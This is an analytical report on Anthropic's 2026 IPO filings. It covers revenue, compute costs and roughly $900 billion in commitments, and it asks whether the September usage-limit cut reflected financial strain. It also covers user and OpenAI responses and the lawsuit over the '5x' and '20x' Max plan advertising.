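Anthropic could have afforded to keep the summer limit. When it cut the limit in September 2026 it held more than $120 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its sales roughly covered its running costs. The accounts show a serious risk further ahead, because Anthropic has promised to spend about $900 billion over two decades, nearly all of it on computing, while many of its customers can leave at short notice.

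The figures come from the S-1 that Anthropic published on 26 October and from the amendments it filed in November. The accounts in the original S-1 ran to the end of June, and Anthropic added unaudited third-quarter figures on 2 November.

### Sales, costs and cash

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, 14 times the figure for a year earlier. About 80% came from customers who pay for what they use, mostly businesses. Operating expenses were about $17 billion, which left an operating loss of $693 million. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, lists the main costs as $8.95 billion for compute and infrastructure, $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships, and $3.15 billion for staff.

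Despite the loss, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, partly because some expenses, such as paying staff in shares, don't use cash. The company also attributed part of the improvement in cash flow to the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers, and that part may not last. It spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets, which left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

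Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up 47% from $11.56 billion in the second quarter. Early press reports put the growth at 45%. Anthropic made an operating loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter, a profit of $974 million in the second, and a loss of $567 million in the third. The first-quarter figure is the first-half result minus the second quarter's.

Rijo quotes Anthropic's two main reasons for the return to a loss. The company spent $5 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than multi-year ones, and it recorded a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. The donation charge used no cash and was more than three times the loss. Excluding that charge and share-based pay, Anthropic made $2.46 billion, or 15% of revenue. That was down from 19% in the second quarter, so the business did become less profitable,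 as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

Anthropic hasn't said which contracts it counts as short-term. The SpaceX agreements would fit, since either side can end them on 90 days' notice. Under the terms disclosed in May alone, Anthropic pays $3.75 billion a quarter at the full rate, which began in July. If those payments are part of the $5 billion, much of the third-quarter loss came from paying for the chips that allowed Anthropic to raise its limits in May.

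Subscription revenue was growing when Anthropic cut the limit. Subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). About $3.2 billion of that came in the first half, which leaves roughly $3.7 billion for the third quarter, more than in the previous six months combined. Subscriptions' share of revenue also rose, from about 20% to 22%.

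### Why was the net loss $80.7 billion?

Anthropic's net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion, about five times its revenue. Almost all of the loss came from convertible notes and similar instruments, which were loans to Anthropic that investors could later exchange for shares.

An invented example shows how this produces a loss. An investor lends a company $10 billion and can exchange the loan for 100 million shares, then worth $100 each. The share price rises to $300. The company now owes the investor shares worth $30 billion, so it records the extra $20 billion as an expense. When the investor takes the shares, the debt disappears without the company paying any cash, but the other shareholders lose out because they own a smaller part of the company.

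Under this accounting, a company reports a larger loss as it becomes more valuable. EconoTimes puts the charge for revaluing these instruments in the first half at $72.4 billion. Franzen found another $8.7 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments. Adding the $0.7 billion operating loss gives $81.8 billion. That is about $1.1 billion more than the net loss, so Anthropic must have had about that much other income, probably mostly interest on its cash.

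Revaluation also accounted for $21.9 billion of the third quarter's $23.3 billion net loss. For the first nine months, AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion, including $94 billion of these charges. Mowshowitz dismisses the first-half loss as an effect of the rising share value and regards the notes as already converted in practice. He is right that the charges used no cash, and the net loss is close to useless for judging whether Anthropic could pay for its subscribers' computing.

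### Does each dollar of computing bring in two dollars?

Kahn reported that Anthropic was making "more than two dollars in revenue for every dollar" it spent on computing infrastructure. The two cost figures in the same article, $2.4 billion for serving and $9.7 billion for research, imply only $1.35 of revenue per dollar. The ratios differ because they cover different periods and use different definitions of computing spending.

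| Period | Computing cost used | Revenue | Cost | Revenue per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | Fortune's serving and research figures, added | $16.3 billion | $12.1 billion | $1.35 |
| First half | Compute and infrastructure | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $1.82 |
| First quarter | Compute and infrastructure | $4.7 billion | About $3.4 billion | About $1.40 |
| Second quarter | Compute and infrastructure | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
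| Third quarter | Compute and infrastructure | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

The claim was true only of the second quarter. Tully traces it to a ratio that Anthropic calls compute efficiency, which reached 2.08 that quarter, up from below 0.7 at the end of 2025. By the time Anthropic published the claim, the third quarter had ended and the ratio had fallen.

Franzen's list of costs confirms that the $12.1 billion in the first row includes more than compute. Staff and sales accounted for $6.3 billion of the $17 billion in total expenses, which leaves at most $10.7 billion for everything else, including compute.

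### How much has Anthropic agreed to spend?

Press reports put Anthropic's commitments between $441 billion and about $800 billion, partly because Anthropic left the total out of the October filing. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the filing gave the total as "more than $" followed by a blank space. Reporters had to add up the contracts themselves and included different ones.

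*Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report republished by KSL, gives an earlier figure from a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the latest figure, based on the amendment of 10 November.

| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Sean |
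| $389.9 billion | Cloud purchases from those three companies and SpaceX | Kahn |
| $441 billion | The 70% that Anthropic can't cancel of seven contracts worth $630 billion | Tully |
| $475 billion | Cloud purchases from all suppliers, including Lambda and Nscale | Kahn |
| $518 billion | Cloud purchases and chip leases with six partners, as of the September report | KSL |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases from all suppliers, plus chip leases | Kahn |
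| About $800 billion | A rough total from the October filing | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September | EconoTimes |
| $900.9 billion | The same, updated on 10 November | EconoTimes |

Two of these totals can be reproduced by adding up their parts. The September report lists $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for chip leases connected with the supplier Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for xAI (SpaceX's AI business) and at least $20 billion for the chip company AMD. These add up to $518.2 billion, and the first four make up 80% of that, which matches the share Reuters described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

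Kahn's $389.9 billion is the sum of $114.5 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $44.9 billion for Microsoft and $120.5 billion for SpaceX. The firm amount is closer to $269 billion, because the SpaceX figure is a maximum and Anthropic can end the SpaceX agreements. Fortune called the full $389.9 billion the least that Anthropic had pledged.

The commitments were also growing quickly. Anthropic's minimum payment to Google rose from $111.1 billion in the September report to $114.5 billion in the October filing and $121.3 billion a week later.

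About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total is for arrangements that Anthropic or the supplier can end, or that depend on conditions not yet met. That leaves about $682 billion of firmer obligations. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for compute under arrangements with no fixed price. Most of this is probably for extra Google chips between 2028 and 2031, which Sean estimates will cost $125 billion to $150 billion.

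### Long contracts and short notice

Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon have a "true-up", which means Anthropic agrees to spend a minimum amount and pays the difference if it uses less. Google's minimum averages $16.5 billion a year until July 2033, though it may vary from year to year. If Anthropic needed only $12 billion of computing in a year with a $16.5 billion minimum, it would pay another $4.5 billion for computing it didn't use. The Amazon contract averages $11 billion a year and runs until April 2036.

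Anthropic's contract with Microsoft began in November 2026 and averages $6.7 billion a year. Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver, but having too few customers doesn't give it the right to cancel. Chip leases can be just as rigid. Franzen describes one that will cost $125.2 billion in rent over five years, or about $25 billion a year, before interest.

Anthropic's customers have promised it far less than it has promised its suppliers. At the end of June, it had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations, which is income it expects from customers but hasn't yet earned. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains that this combines money customers have paid in advance with the rest of their non-cancellable contracts. The total was less than one quarter's revenue and about 15% of the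 $70.7 billion Anthropic owes its suppliers in the year from October 2026.

To narrow this gap, Anthropic offers large customers cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, Kahn reported. That would pass some of the risk to those customers.

So far, customers have mostly bought more. Rijo gives Anthropic's net revenue retention as about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to more than 11,900. But these figures come from a boom, and a customer that multiplied its spending in a year without a contract could cut it just as quickly.

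Anthropic has to order capacity far ahead of demand, so it plans around a low-growth forecast, near the 10th percentile, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025. It tries to buy only as much as it could still afford if growth came out lower than in nine cases out of ten. A company that buys this cautiously will usually be short of compute, and very short when demand grows as fast as it did in early 2026. Usage limits are partly a result of that caution. Anthropic hasn't published the forecast, so it is hard to judge from outside whether $900 billion of commitments still fits such a cautious one.

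### The share sale

Anthropic raised a large reserve in November by selling shares. It planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). On 18 November it priced a larger sale of 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Trading was due to begin on the Nasdaq on 19 November under the symbol ANT, and the sale was due to close the next day.

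Anthropic's IPO was worth $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. It was the largest IPO ever by initial proceeds, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Existing shareholders were selling about $2 billion of the shares, so Anthropic's part was $79.4 billion before the banks' fees.

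The sale could raise up to $12.2 billion more, because Anthropic gave the banks handling it 30 days, until about 18 December, to buy up to 147 million more shares. EconoTimes also reported plans for a separate $26 billion placement of shares.

### What if growth slowed sharply?

Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to come due before the end of 2030. Of that, $70.7 billion is for the first year, which leaves about $381 billion over the next three and a quarter years, or an average of $117 billion a year. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year.

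Excluding compute, the donation charge and share-based pay, Anthropic's expenses were about $4.6 billion in the third quarter, or $19 billion a year after rounding up. At that rate, total costs would be about $90 billion in the first year and $136 billion in each later year. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale would bring that to about $211 billion.

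The table shows the cash left at the end of each year in three cases. In the first, revenue grows by 20% a year from the third-quarter pace. In the second, it stays at that pace. In the third, it immediately falls by 30% and never recovers, for instance because a price war forces Anthropic to charge less for the same amount of use.

| Year to the end of September | Costs | Cash left, 20% growth | Cash left, no growth | Cash left, 30% fall |
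|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $90 billion | $203 billion | $189 billion | $169 billion |
| 2028 | $136 billion | $165 billion | $121 billion | $80 billion |
| 2029 | $136 billion | $146 billion | $53 billion | −$8 billion |
| 2030 | $136 billion | $151 billion | −$15 billion | −$97 billion |

If Anthropic grew 20% a year, far slower than it has recently, it would never come close to running out of cash. With no growth, its cash would last more than three years, and with the 30% fall, just under three.

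Some of the assumptions behind these rough estimates favor Anthropic. Its other costs will probably rise, and it may need more compute than it has ordered. It could also get into trouble well before its cash ran out. Franzen notes that missing some payments could put it in default on other contracts too. But Anthropic would have time to react. If it ended contracts worth $30 billion a year from October 2027, perhaps including SpaceX's, it would finish the no-growth case with $75 billion instead of a shortfall. It could also borrow or sell more shares, though investors would be much less willing to provide money in a slump.

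To cover its costs in the second year, Anthropic needs about $136 billion in revenue, twice the third-quarter pace. Revenue would reach that level in less than six months if it kept growing at 47% a quarter. It has grown twelvefold in a year, so doubling within two years doesn't look especially hard.

### Are computing costs growing faster than sales?

On the favourable view of the accounts, Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its computing costs. In the first half of 2025, it earned 50 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. A year later it earned $1.82, because revenue had grown 14-fold while the cost of compute grew less than fourfold. On this view the third quarter was a temporary setback. Anthropic told investors that it would replace the expensive short-term compute as long-term capacity became available, some of it in data centres dedicated to its own use.

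That could make a large difference. If the short-term compute cost 50% more than the same capacity under a long contract (Anthropic hasn't given the real premium), the $5 billion of short-term compute would have cost $3.3 billion at long-contract prices. Anthropic would then have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion in the third quarter and earned $2.07 for each dollar of compute, almost the same as in the second quarter.

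Critics give more weight to the latest quarter and to prices. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute costs rose by $4.3 billion, or about 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Anthropic also told investors that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts had reduced its revenue growth in the quarter by about $600 million.

Falling prices would hurt Anthropic more than falling use would hurt a company that could cut its purchases. If Anthropic's prices had been 10% lower in the third quarter and customers had used the same number of tokens, it would have lost $1.7 billion of revenue and saved nothing on chips, reducing its adjusted profit from $2.5 billion to $0.8 billion. A price fall of about 15% would have wiped out that profit. Lower prices might increase use, but Anthropic could serve the extra demand only if it had spare chips.

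Both views fit the accounts, and one unusual quarter isn't enough to decide between them. If the favourable view is right, revenue per dollar of compute should recover during 2027 as the long-term sites open. If revenue stays below two dollars per dollar of compute after that, the short-term contracts were not the main problem.

### Was the cut a sign of financial distress?

Anthropic was not in financial distress when it announced the cut. Its cash and short-term investments rose from about $122 billion at the end of June to $131.9 billion at the end of September. Together with $14.8 billion of unused credit, that was about twice what it owed on its commitments over the following year. By the estimate from its first-half accounts, the cut could save at most $0.4 billion in six months, or 0.3% of its cash and short-term investments. A company worried about running out of money would have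 looked for bigger savings and would not have matched $2 billion of donations, as Anthropic did.

Anthropic might instead have wanted to show investors better results before the share sale. The timing makes this somewhat plausible, since it had been preparing the sale since at least June. But the new limit applied for only the last 17 days of the third quarter, and at the first half's serving costs it would have saved less than $40 million. Even if those costs had tripled, the saving would have been about $110 million, too little to turn a $567 million loss into a profit. The effect on later quarters would be larger, so the accounts don't rule out that Anthropic wanted to improve its margins in the longer run.

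The $5 billion of short-term compute suggests a more ordinary financial motive. Anthropic was already paying well above its usual price for extra capacity, so the compute subscribers used beyond 125 units may have been some of the most expensive it bought.

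## How did users, rivals and the courts respond, and what changed afterwards?

Users complained loudly about the September cut, but there appear to be no published figures on how many cancelled or moved to a rival. Anthropic did not bring back the 150-unit limit. On 30 October it lifted the five-hour limit for most subscribers on its $200 plan. A week later, a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit over Anthropic's Max advertising go ahead.

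### What did users object to?

Much of the criticism was about the wording. *Kuriozalna promocja Anthropic* (2026), an article in the Polish computer magazine PC Format, called the "increase" embarrassing and said users could only laugh through their tears. Commenters on Hacker News called it "doublespeak", according to paddo.

After sixteen weeks, people had also got used to the larger allowance. Paddo argues that Anthropic should have ended the promotion on the first end date or made the higher limit permanent, instead of repeatedly extending it.

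That would have been clearer, but possibly worse for subscribers. If Anthropic wasn't ready to commit to 150 units permanently, the alternative was a return to 100 on 14 July. The extensions gave subscribers another 62 days at 150. Someone who used the whole allowance got about 440 extra units, or more than four weeks' worth at the standard limit.

Posts like these show what annoyed people but not how many cancelled, because satisfied users have little reason to post and someone who complains may go on paying.

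### Did subscribers leave?

Anthropic's latest accounts show little about how many users cancelled over the new limit. Subscription revenue grew strongly in the third quarter, but the quarter ended on 30 September, 17 days after the limit began. Many people who cancelled in September would already have paid for the month, so even a large number of cancellations would barely have affected the quarter's revenue.

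The fourth-quarter accounts will cover a full three months under the new limit, but they will be hard to interpret because Anthropic also released new models and changed its $200 plan that quarter, and OpenAI raised its own limits.

Subscriber numbers also can't show whether people are keeping their Claude plan but gradually moving to OpenAI's Codex, as paddo expects. Anthropic could check its own data for a drop in those subscribers' token use. But the cut also reduced how many tokens heavy users could use, so even Anthropic might struggle to separate the two effects.

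### OpenAI's competing offer

Thibault Sottiaux, who runs Codex and ChatGPT at OpenAI, responded on 31 August, two days after Anthropic's announcement. He said that OpenAI's $200 plan gave 20 times the weekly use of its cheaper Plus plan and had no five-hour limit. By contrast, the "20x" in the name of Anthropic's $200 plan applied only to each five-hour session.

Sottiaux's figure was a rival's sales claim, and it compares only two OpenAI plans. If Plus allowed half as much work per week as Claude Pro, 20 times Plus would equal 10 times Pro, which is what Anthropic now lists for its own $200 plan. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of the Pro allowance, so the figure isn't enough to tell which company offered more for $200.

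OpenAI raised its usage allowances in late October. *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site 智东西, says that OpenAI doubled the allowances for Codex and ChatGPT Work on its $100, $200 and $500 Pro plans and on Business Premium. *Claude宣布取消5小时限制！首批Ultra用户已“解封”* (梦瑶, 2026) says that OpenAI doubled the allowance for Plus. The first account is more likely to be right about which plans changed, because it lists them by name, but OpenAI may have doubled the allowances on both sets of plans.

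This difference affects Sottiaux's ratio. If the August figure was correct and OpenAI doubled only the larger plans, the $200 plan would now give 40 times the weekly use of Plus. If OpenAI doubled Plus as well, the ratio would still be 20. Neither report gives an end date for the increase, so OpenAI's limits could change again by December.

### The lawsuit over "5x" and "20x"

On 14 June 2026, Karl Kahn, a Claude subscriber in Washington, DC, sued Anthropic in the federal court for the Northern District of California over how it labelled its Max plans. Anthropic announced the September cut eleven weeks later. The cut reduced every plan's weekly limit by the same proportion, so the ratios between plans did not change.

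Kahn's *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief* (2026) describes the sales pages that an Anthropic customer would see. The plans page offered "5x or 20x more usage than Pro". The next page repeated the multiples beside the prices and advertised a 50% saving with Max 20x. That saving holds if the multiples apply to everything the customer gets. Max 5x would then provide five times Pro's usage for $100, or $20 per Pro-sized allowance, compared with $10 on Max 20x.

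The complaint contrasts those multiples with the weekly Sonnet hours in Anthropic's July 2025 emails, which imply 3.5 and 6 times Pro. At those ratios, a Pro-sized weekly allowance cost $20 a month on Pro, about $29 on Max 5x and about $33 on Max 20x. Buyers of the $200 plan therefore paid roughly 17% more per unit of weekly use than buyers of the $100 plan, rather than 50% less.

Kahn also puts the Max 20x allowance at six to eight times Pro's. The upper figure is weaker because Anthropic's email to Pro subscribers gave no estimate for Opus. The complaint therefore assumes that Pro included a fifth of the Opus hours on Max 5x, which relies on the "5x" claim that the complaint disputes for Sonnet.

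Anthropic's help pages now give more generous weekly multiples, which 林 (2026), in *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制*, summarised on 1 November.

| Plan | Monthly fee | Multiple of Pro in the old advertising | Weekly multiple in the July 2025 emails (Sonnet) | Weekly multiple listed in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max 5x, now Max | $100 | 5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Max 20x, now Ultra | $200 | 20 | 6 | 10 |

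On the November figures, a Pro-sized weekly allowance costs $20 a month on all three plans. It isn't clear when the ratios changed. Anthropic may have raised the Max limits relative to Pro after July 2025, or the estimates in hours may never have matched the real limits closely. One subscriber quoted in the complaint measured 1.4 to 2.5 times as much weekly use on Max 20x as on Max 5x. The ratios implied by the emails (1.7) and the current pages (2) both fall within that range.

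The date of the change could matter to the case. If Max 5x already gave five times Pro's weekly use by early 2026, people who bought it after that got the advertised amount. Buyers of Max 20x would still have a complaint, since they got at most 10 times Pro's weekly use.

### Anthropic's defence and the November ruling

Anthropic declined to comment when Kahn sued, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max*. In September it asked the court to dismiss the case, which it called a "failed effort to accuse Anthropic of deception", and said it had never promised fixed usage (Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*). It mainly argued that "more usage" meant more usage per session, and that its website disclosed the weekly limits. By then a second subscriber, Solomon Smith, had joined Kahn as a plaintiff.

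Magistrate Judge Alex Tse of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in the *Order on Motion to Dismiss* of 6 November that "the advertising in question is plausibly misleading". Customers pay by the month, so they could reasonably expect 5 or 20 times Pro's usage over a month. The explanation that the multiples applied per session was two links away from the main sales pages.

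At this stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decide only whether they could support a case, so the ruling doesn't establish that Anthropic misled anyone. Tse noted that courts rarely dismiss deceptive advertising claims this early, because whether an advertisement deceives people is usually a question of fact.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* that Tse let the claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract continue. Smith can also sue under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, which bans deceptive advertising to consumers. Kahn can't for now, because the complaint didn't show that Kahn used Claude for personal rather than commercial purposes. This could limit who can use that law, since many Max subscribers presumably bought the plan for work. Tse dismissed the claims under California's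 unfair competition and false advertising laws, but let the plaintiffs rewrite the failed claims.

One of the claims Tse rejected was that Anthropic acted unfairly by tightening usage limits during a billing period. This claim bears more directly on the September cut, because it would probably be the obvious argument for a subscriber whose limit fell from 150 to 125 partway through a month they had already paid for.

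Few monthly subscribers could argue that they got less than they had been told to expect when they paid. Anyone who paid after 29 August could have known about the cut. Those who paid between about 15 and 28 August could not, but Anthropic's published terms at the time said the limit would go back to 100 by the start of September, so they got more than those terms offered. Annual subscribers who paid during the promotion were in a similar position, because Anthropic had always described the increase as temporary.

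Kahn and Smith want to represent thousands of subscribers in a proposed class action, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic因Claude Max“5倍20倍用量”宣传被诉 美国法院裁定需应诉* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. The court had not yet decided whether they could at the time of the ruling.

### The $200 plan loses its five-hour limit

On 30 October, a week before the ruling, Anthropic renamed its Max 5x plan Max and its Max 20x plan Ultra, and removed the five-hour limit for verified Ultra accounts. Prices and weekly allowances stayed the same, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Pro and Max subscribers kept both the five-hour and weekly limits.

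The new names no longer include the "20x" challenged in Kahn's lawsuit. None of the coverage attributes this to the lawsuit, and Anthropic had another reason to drop the label, because verified Ultra subscribers no longer had a session limit to multiply.

Verification is automatic. 林 explains that Anthropic looks at the account and its payment history, among other things, to guard against fraud and abuse. Confirming a phone number at checkout is a separate step and doesn't lift the limit by itself. Most existing subscribers qualified at once. New ones have to wait, and Anthropic doesn't say how long. Once they pass, the bar for the current session disappears from the usage page.

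Removing the five-hour limit lets people use up their weekly allowance sooner but doesn't make it any larger. In the illustrative example used earlier, a subscriber has 125 units a week and 30 per five-hour session. If they use 15 units an hour, then with the five-hour limit they would work for two hours, wait three for the next session, and run out of weekly allowance after 20 hours and 20 minutes. Without the limit, they would run out after 8 hours and 20 minutes. They would save 12 hours of waiting between sessions, but might then have to wait more than six and a half days for the weekly reset.

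The October change is a real improvement for people who code in long bursts. It also required fairly little extra computing from Anthropic, because the weekly limit still caps each subscriber's total use. The main drawback for Anthropic is that heavy users can now all work at full speed at the same time. Anthropic had tightened session limits in March to prevent this, so the October change suggests that it had become less worried about peak hours, at least for these users.

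Some users were unimpressed, and one joked on X that Anthropic's newest models would use up a five-hour session so quickly that the only remedy was to buy the $200 plan. Sottiaux replied to the announcement by mentioning a 28-day reset period, which 智东西 took as a sign of how competitive the market had become. If OpenAI or Anthropic counted usage over 28 days, a subscriber with 125 units a week could use all 500 at any point in the four weeks. This would suit people whose workload varies, but someone who used them all in the first week would then wait at least three weeks for the reset.

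### Did "visibility and control" arrive?

Paddo was sceptical of this August promise from the start because Anthropic gave no number, saying only that subscribers would feel they were getting more from Claude.

Subscribers on the $200 plan did get more control, since they can now decide how to spread their allowance over the week. Max and Ultra subscribers also got API credits in October. Pro subscribers got neither. The coverage of the October changes doesn't connect them to the August promise, so Anthropic may have had something else in mind.

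Information about the limits improved less. Anthropic now states how the weekly allowances on Max and Ultra compare with Pro, which buyers in 2025 had to work out from other people's emails. Buyers can see that Ultra gives twice the weekly use of Max for twice the price, so the choice between them depends mostly on the five-hour limit and extras such as early access to new features. But the usage page still shows percentages and reset times, and Anthropic has not said how much work a full Pro allowance covers.

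The latest detailed descriptions of the weekly limits date from early November. 凤凰网's *Anthropic取消Claude Ultra已验证账户5小时限额，周度用量限制仍保留* (2026), published on 2 November, says that Ultra's weekly limit was still 10 times Pro's and that Fable had a separate weekly limit. Either the August report that Anthropic would remove the separate Fable limit on 14 September was wrong, or Anthropic later brought the limit back.

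The October changes did not affect weekly allowances, so the limit was still 125 units at the start of November. It is probably the same in December, but Anthropic has changed its limits often and at short notice, so the current help page is a more reliable guide for subscribers planning their usage.
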